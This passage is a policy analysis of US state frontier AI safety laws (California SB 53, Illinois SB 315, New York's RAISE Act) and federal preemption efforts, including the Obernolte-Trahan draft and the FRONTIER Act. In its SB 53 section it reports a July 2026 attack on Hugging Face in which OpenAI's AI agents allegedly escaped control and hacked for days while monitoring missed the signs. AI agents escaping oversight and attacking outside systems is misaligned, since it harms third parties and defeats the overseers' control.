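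The week SB 315 passed, Hashim called it "not a particularly burdensome bill" but "meaningfully stronger than anything that has come before" in Transformer. He pointed out that it covers only the very largest developers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have endorsed it if they expected compliance to be onerous. Their endorsement is decent evidence about cost, since they will have to pay for the audits, but weaker evidence about safety, because companies may also welcome an undemanding audit. Hashim listed accrediting auditors, setting safety standards and requiring outside tests of models as possible next steps, and these would address most of the gaps.

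Illinois's whistleblower protections are closer to California's than Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests. It says Illinois goes further by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates and by opening a state hotline to employees. But SB 53 also requires the channel and the updates, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's Attorney General also already runs a whistleblower hotline.

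### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and California does not have to publish its first summary of safety incidents until January 2027. The public evidence so far comes largely from two episodes involving OpenAI.

One case suggests that disclosure can work without an insider. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation as a possible violation of SB 53 in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, it caught the problem by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. Ford underestimated this kind of check. But it works best for finding missing documents, and outsiders cannot use it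 to tell whether a published assessment is accurate.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reflects much worse on the law. It lasted about two and a half days, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, because the law's loss-of-control category applies only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener regards this as a mistake. The late amendments may not have caused this gap, because the Assembly analysis does not specify which incident categories were broader before them.

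California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. These are allegations, and OpenAI's answer may contradict them. The suit lends some support to Ford's point about courts, since a company's public assurances have become evidence against it. But it also shows how little the public can rely on those assurances if nobody checks them. An annual audit could not have stopped a three-day attack, though it might have exposed poor monitoring beforehand if OpenAI's framework had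 promised better.

Supporters of lighter rules have a good argument about timing. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, compared the three state laws in October 2026. His *Regulating the Frontier* concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* goes further, arguing that SB 53 leaves companies room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge.

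The Hugging Face attack weakens Reason's claim about data, because the law did not entitle the state to a report of a serious and very public loss of control. Bailey's argument is stronger, since a technical standard written in 2025 could easily have been out of date by the time of the attack. But that is an argument against setting standards too early, and an audit of whether a company kept its own promises doesn't set any. NetChoice makes a better objection to audits, which is that the profession barely exists yet.

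*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. It argues that acting too early could lock in bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed, so the state should first make companies reveal what they know. It calls the law a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and wants California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the working group that first set out this approach and now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, now works at OpenAI. Despite these ties, the improvements the report recommends support the critics. SB 53 has made companies disclose more, but it does little to let the state verify what they disclose.

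California has begun to address this with two auditing bills that Newsom signed in 2026, although neither requires an AI company to undergo an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and that, from 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register. Under SB 813, courts can consider an audit as evidence about whether a company took reasonable care, but the audit does not settle whether the company is liable for harm.

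On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations, drawn up with four outside experts, that go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. In the same announcement, Newsom attacked President Trump for leaving AI regulation "up to the companies themselves". SB 53 also lets companies set their own safety standards, though it requires them to follow the standards they set. The recommendations still need legislation, and Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. A bill passed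 in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audits start.

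## Whether state laws help or hinder a federal law

Congress could overrule California before any such bill takes effect. Since May 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Hashim thinks these efforts have backfired, because they delayed a federal law while states passed stricter ones that Congress will now have to match.

### The case for one federal rule

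A developer trains a model once and releases it across the country. Building a separate version for Illinois would rarely be worth the cost, so the strictest big state ends up setting the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. That is a good reason to want a federal rule, even when a state's law is well written.

The White House has made a similar argument to Congress, saying that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It wanted Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep enforcing general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children. Tech Policy Press' *US House committee advances 10 year moratorium on state AI regulation* reports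 that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, credits a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes with helping online commerce grow. But that moratorium limited taxes, so it is weak evidence about safety rules.

Complying with several states' laws has so far added only a modest burden. From January 2027, a large developer will have to report the same incident to three states and help fund the schemes in two of them. But none of the three laws forbids anything that another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest on each point. Conflicts would become more likely if many more states passed such laws, for example if two of them required different danger thresholds or different approved auditors.

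The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, so Congress clearly can set a single national rule. It is harder to argue that the state laws are invalid while Congress does nothing. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs their local benefit. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. A developer would have to show that publishing safety plans is a serious burden, but Anthropic has said that it and its main rivals already did most of what SB 53 requires.

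### Ball and Leicht's proposed bargain

The first big attempt to block state laws offered safety advocates nothing in return. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the proposal from a budget bill. That autumn two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption in exchange for federal regulation of frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about other harms.

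Hashim summarized Leicht and Ball's case in his October 2025 Transformer article, *A deal not worth making*. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out worries about catastrophes as AI became a bigger political issue. The industry's new super PACs were a further threat. Leicht and Ball concluded that safety advocates should settle quickly, before their position got worse.

Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He thought the super PACs were less dangerous than they looked, since there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's equivalent, had swung elections. He also doubted that a broad deal could pass. It would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats would demand exemptions, and each exemption would lose Republican votes. He also argued that advocates who betrayed their allies would struggle to find new ones, and that they would need allies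 even more if Leicht was right that frontier safety would soon get less attention.

He would still have accepted preemption limited to frontier safety in return for federal transparency rules, a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and perhaps a testing regime.

So far, Hashim has been right about the advocates' bargaining power. By late June 2026, super PACs favoring safety rules had outspent the industry's, and the next serious federal proposal offered more than he had asked for. But Leicht and Ball were right to worry about time, since more than a year later Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law.

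### Trump's order against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over them. The order also made states with "onerous AI laws" ineligible for money from BEAD, a federal broadband program. A leaked draft included criticism of SB 53 that was not in the final order, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. In the order, Trump also promised that the administration's proposal for a federal law would leave lawful state child-safety rules alone.

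Hashim wrote in the same issue that the order was meant to scare states and was "possibly unconstitutional". He did not explain the legal problem, but a president needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to cancel a state law. Hashim expected Democratic states such as California and New York to ignore the order while lawsuits dragged on, which would leave companies with less certainty. He pointed out that the AI industry had not asked for the order.

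He was right about those two states. SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Illinois then went further than either state.

Pressure from the White House seems to have worked better in Republican Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill with the same thresholds as SB 53 and a similar deadline for reporting incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, but the episode suggests that the president can discourage state laws mainly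 where his own party is in charge.

### Hashim's argument that delay backfired

Hashim made his case about federal delay in Transformer in May 2026, the week Illinois passed SB 315. It runs as follows:

1. Opponents of regulation kept Washington from acting by disrupting executive orders, pushing for sweeping preemption and running down the clock on a federal framework.
2. The delay gave states time to pass their own laws, and Illinois passed the strictest yet.
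3. Safety advocates will not trade strong state laws for a weak federal one, so each stronger state law raises what they demand in Washington.
4. Opponents will therefore end up with a tougher federal law than they could have had a year earlier.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state bills, told Hashim that advocates have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Hashim applied this argument to an offer from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make transparency mandatory in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Hashim thought SB 315 had made that offer untenable because audits were now "the new table stakes for any federal deal".

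The argument assumes that advocates can block a deal they dislike. Hashim himself cast doubt on this a week later in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, where he wrote that safety advocates would not decide whether a federal bill passed. Their objections matter only if enough members of Congress share them, which is plausible in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But Congress does not have to match the state laws it overrides, and a majority with enough votes could replace all three with a weaker federal law. Stricter state laws also give companies more reason to lobby for one.

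States also might not keep passing stricter laws. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act until it was roughly as strict as California's SB 53, and Utah passed nothing. A court could also strike down a state law, perhaps on free-speech grounds like those NetChoice raised against RAISE, and advocates would lose the leverage that law gave them.

The federal government can also act on AI without passing a law. Under a June 2026 executive order, the White House set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models before release, but it showed the rules only to a few companies. Hashim argued in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* that the only lasting remedy was for Congress to take control of AI governance. He did not discuss state laws in that piece. A voluntary program doesn't override state laws, but those laws gave advocates no leverage over this one, because the White House did not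 need their votes to set it up.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The first test of Hashim's claim about audits came within a week, on 4 June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for comment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) took much of its approach to disclosure from SB 53. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also used the same thresholds as SB 53 to define a frontier model and a large developer.

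The draft had stricter incident rules than SB 53. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The maximum fine was $1 million for each day a violation continued, and state attorneys general could sue for it.

Its audits also went further than those in SB 315. Large developers would need an audit every six months from an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would check whether a company followed its framework, as in Illinois, and also whether the framework was adequate, so a company could not pass by promising very little. However, the draft counted risk reduction as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so an auditor who expected enormous benefits could approve a very dangerous model.

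Hashim's prediction about audits was correct, at least for this proposal. But the Illinois vote cannot have caused the proposal's audit provisions, because a licensing system for auditors takes more than a week to write, although the drafters could have anticipated SB 315. The thresholds and deadlines that the proposal shares with SB 53 are better evidence that state laws influence federal ones.

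The draft also had gaps. A company could face fines for refusing an audit or withholding records, but the draft set no fine for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. Hashim noticed this, and a Trahan aide told him the bill they introduced would make companies do what the auditor considered necessary. Audit reports would go to the federal center and be exempt from public-records requests, whereas Illinois will make companies publish a redacted copy. The draft also exempted developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue from its disclosure and audit rules. A lab with no revenue that had spent $300 million on computing would have no duties under those rules, not even the basic ones that the three states impose.

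### The price of the draft

In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy models. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but Roll Call found nothing in the text to distinguish that from preempting them. The federal disclosure rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since companies would have a year to publish their first frameworks, those frameworks might be enforceable for only two years.

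Critics disagreed about how much else the draft would block. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that many state AI laws would survive, including those on companion chatbots. Hashim thought it could still block some child-safety bills without replacing them. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, predicted that the tech industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". Even if judges read the clause narrowly, companies could use the uncertainty to delay state laws.

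Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft mostly met that test for frontier models, except that it exempted small companies and kept the audits secret. It met the test less well if its preemption clause also covered other subjects.

Transformer, in another piece signed by Hashim, called this the "best, most serious AI safety bill yet". It offered almost everything he had wanted in October, plus audits, but he did not endorse it. He objected that even a narrower version of the clause would prevent states from strengthening their frontier laws. His own October proposal would have done the same, so he seems to be demanding more than he did then, much as he predicted in May that advocates in general would.

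Leicht again favored a deal, arguing that passing the bill would start building the federal capacity to govern AI, while waiting for a Democratic Congress to write a better one would mean delay. Hashim conceded that this delay could be very harmful. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

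On frontier safety alone, the draft looked like a good trade because companies would have faced tougher audits, possibly sooner than the Illinois ones due in 2028. Whether that was worth three years without new state laws depends on what laws states would have passed in that time.

### What became of the draft

The draft has not become law. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the draft's sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The new bill kept audits, incident reporting and heavier duties for bigger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

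It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as BillTrack50 notes. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. In return, states could not impose new risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting duties on developers, though they could still protect consumers and children.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Transformer reported in August that Obernolte was pressing for a committee vote in September. By 17 September, the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal at the end of November. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January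 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim had warned in June that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and that Republican leaders were also skeptical.

Trahan has since moved toward the states' position. On 19 November she published a section-by-section outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. This is the best evidence so far for Hashim's view that advocates can demand more as state laws get stronger. But Broadband Breakfast attributes the outline to Trahan, not Obernolte. The outline would also give up the single national rule that attracts many supporters of preemption, so the bill could lose Republican votes.

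### What states have done since SB 315

California has since taken up all three next steps that Hashim listed in May, but only its auditing bills have become law. Safety standards and outside testing are still recommendations.

Utah may try again to pass a version of Fiefia's bill. He beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote and will join the chamber where the bill died. Another attempt would test whether Republican states are willing to defy the White House. But his 2026 bill was closer to SB 53 than to SB 315, so passing it would spread the existing rules without making them much stricter.

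The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block much of what California and Utah are considering, because both states want to impose duties on developers in the areas the act reserves for the federal government. Under Trahan's November outline, California could still adopt stricter standards and require outside testing.
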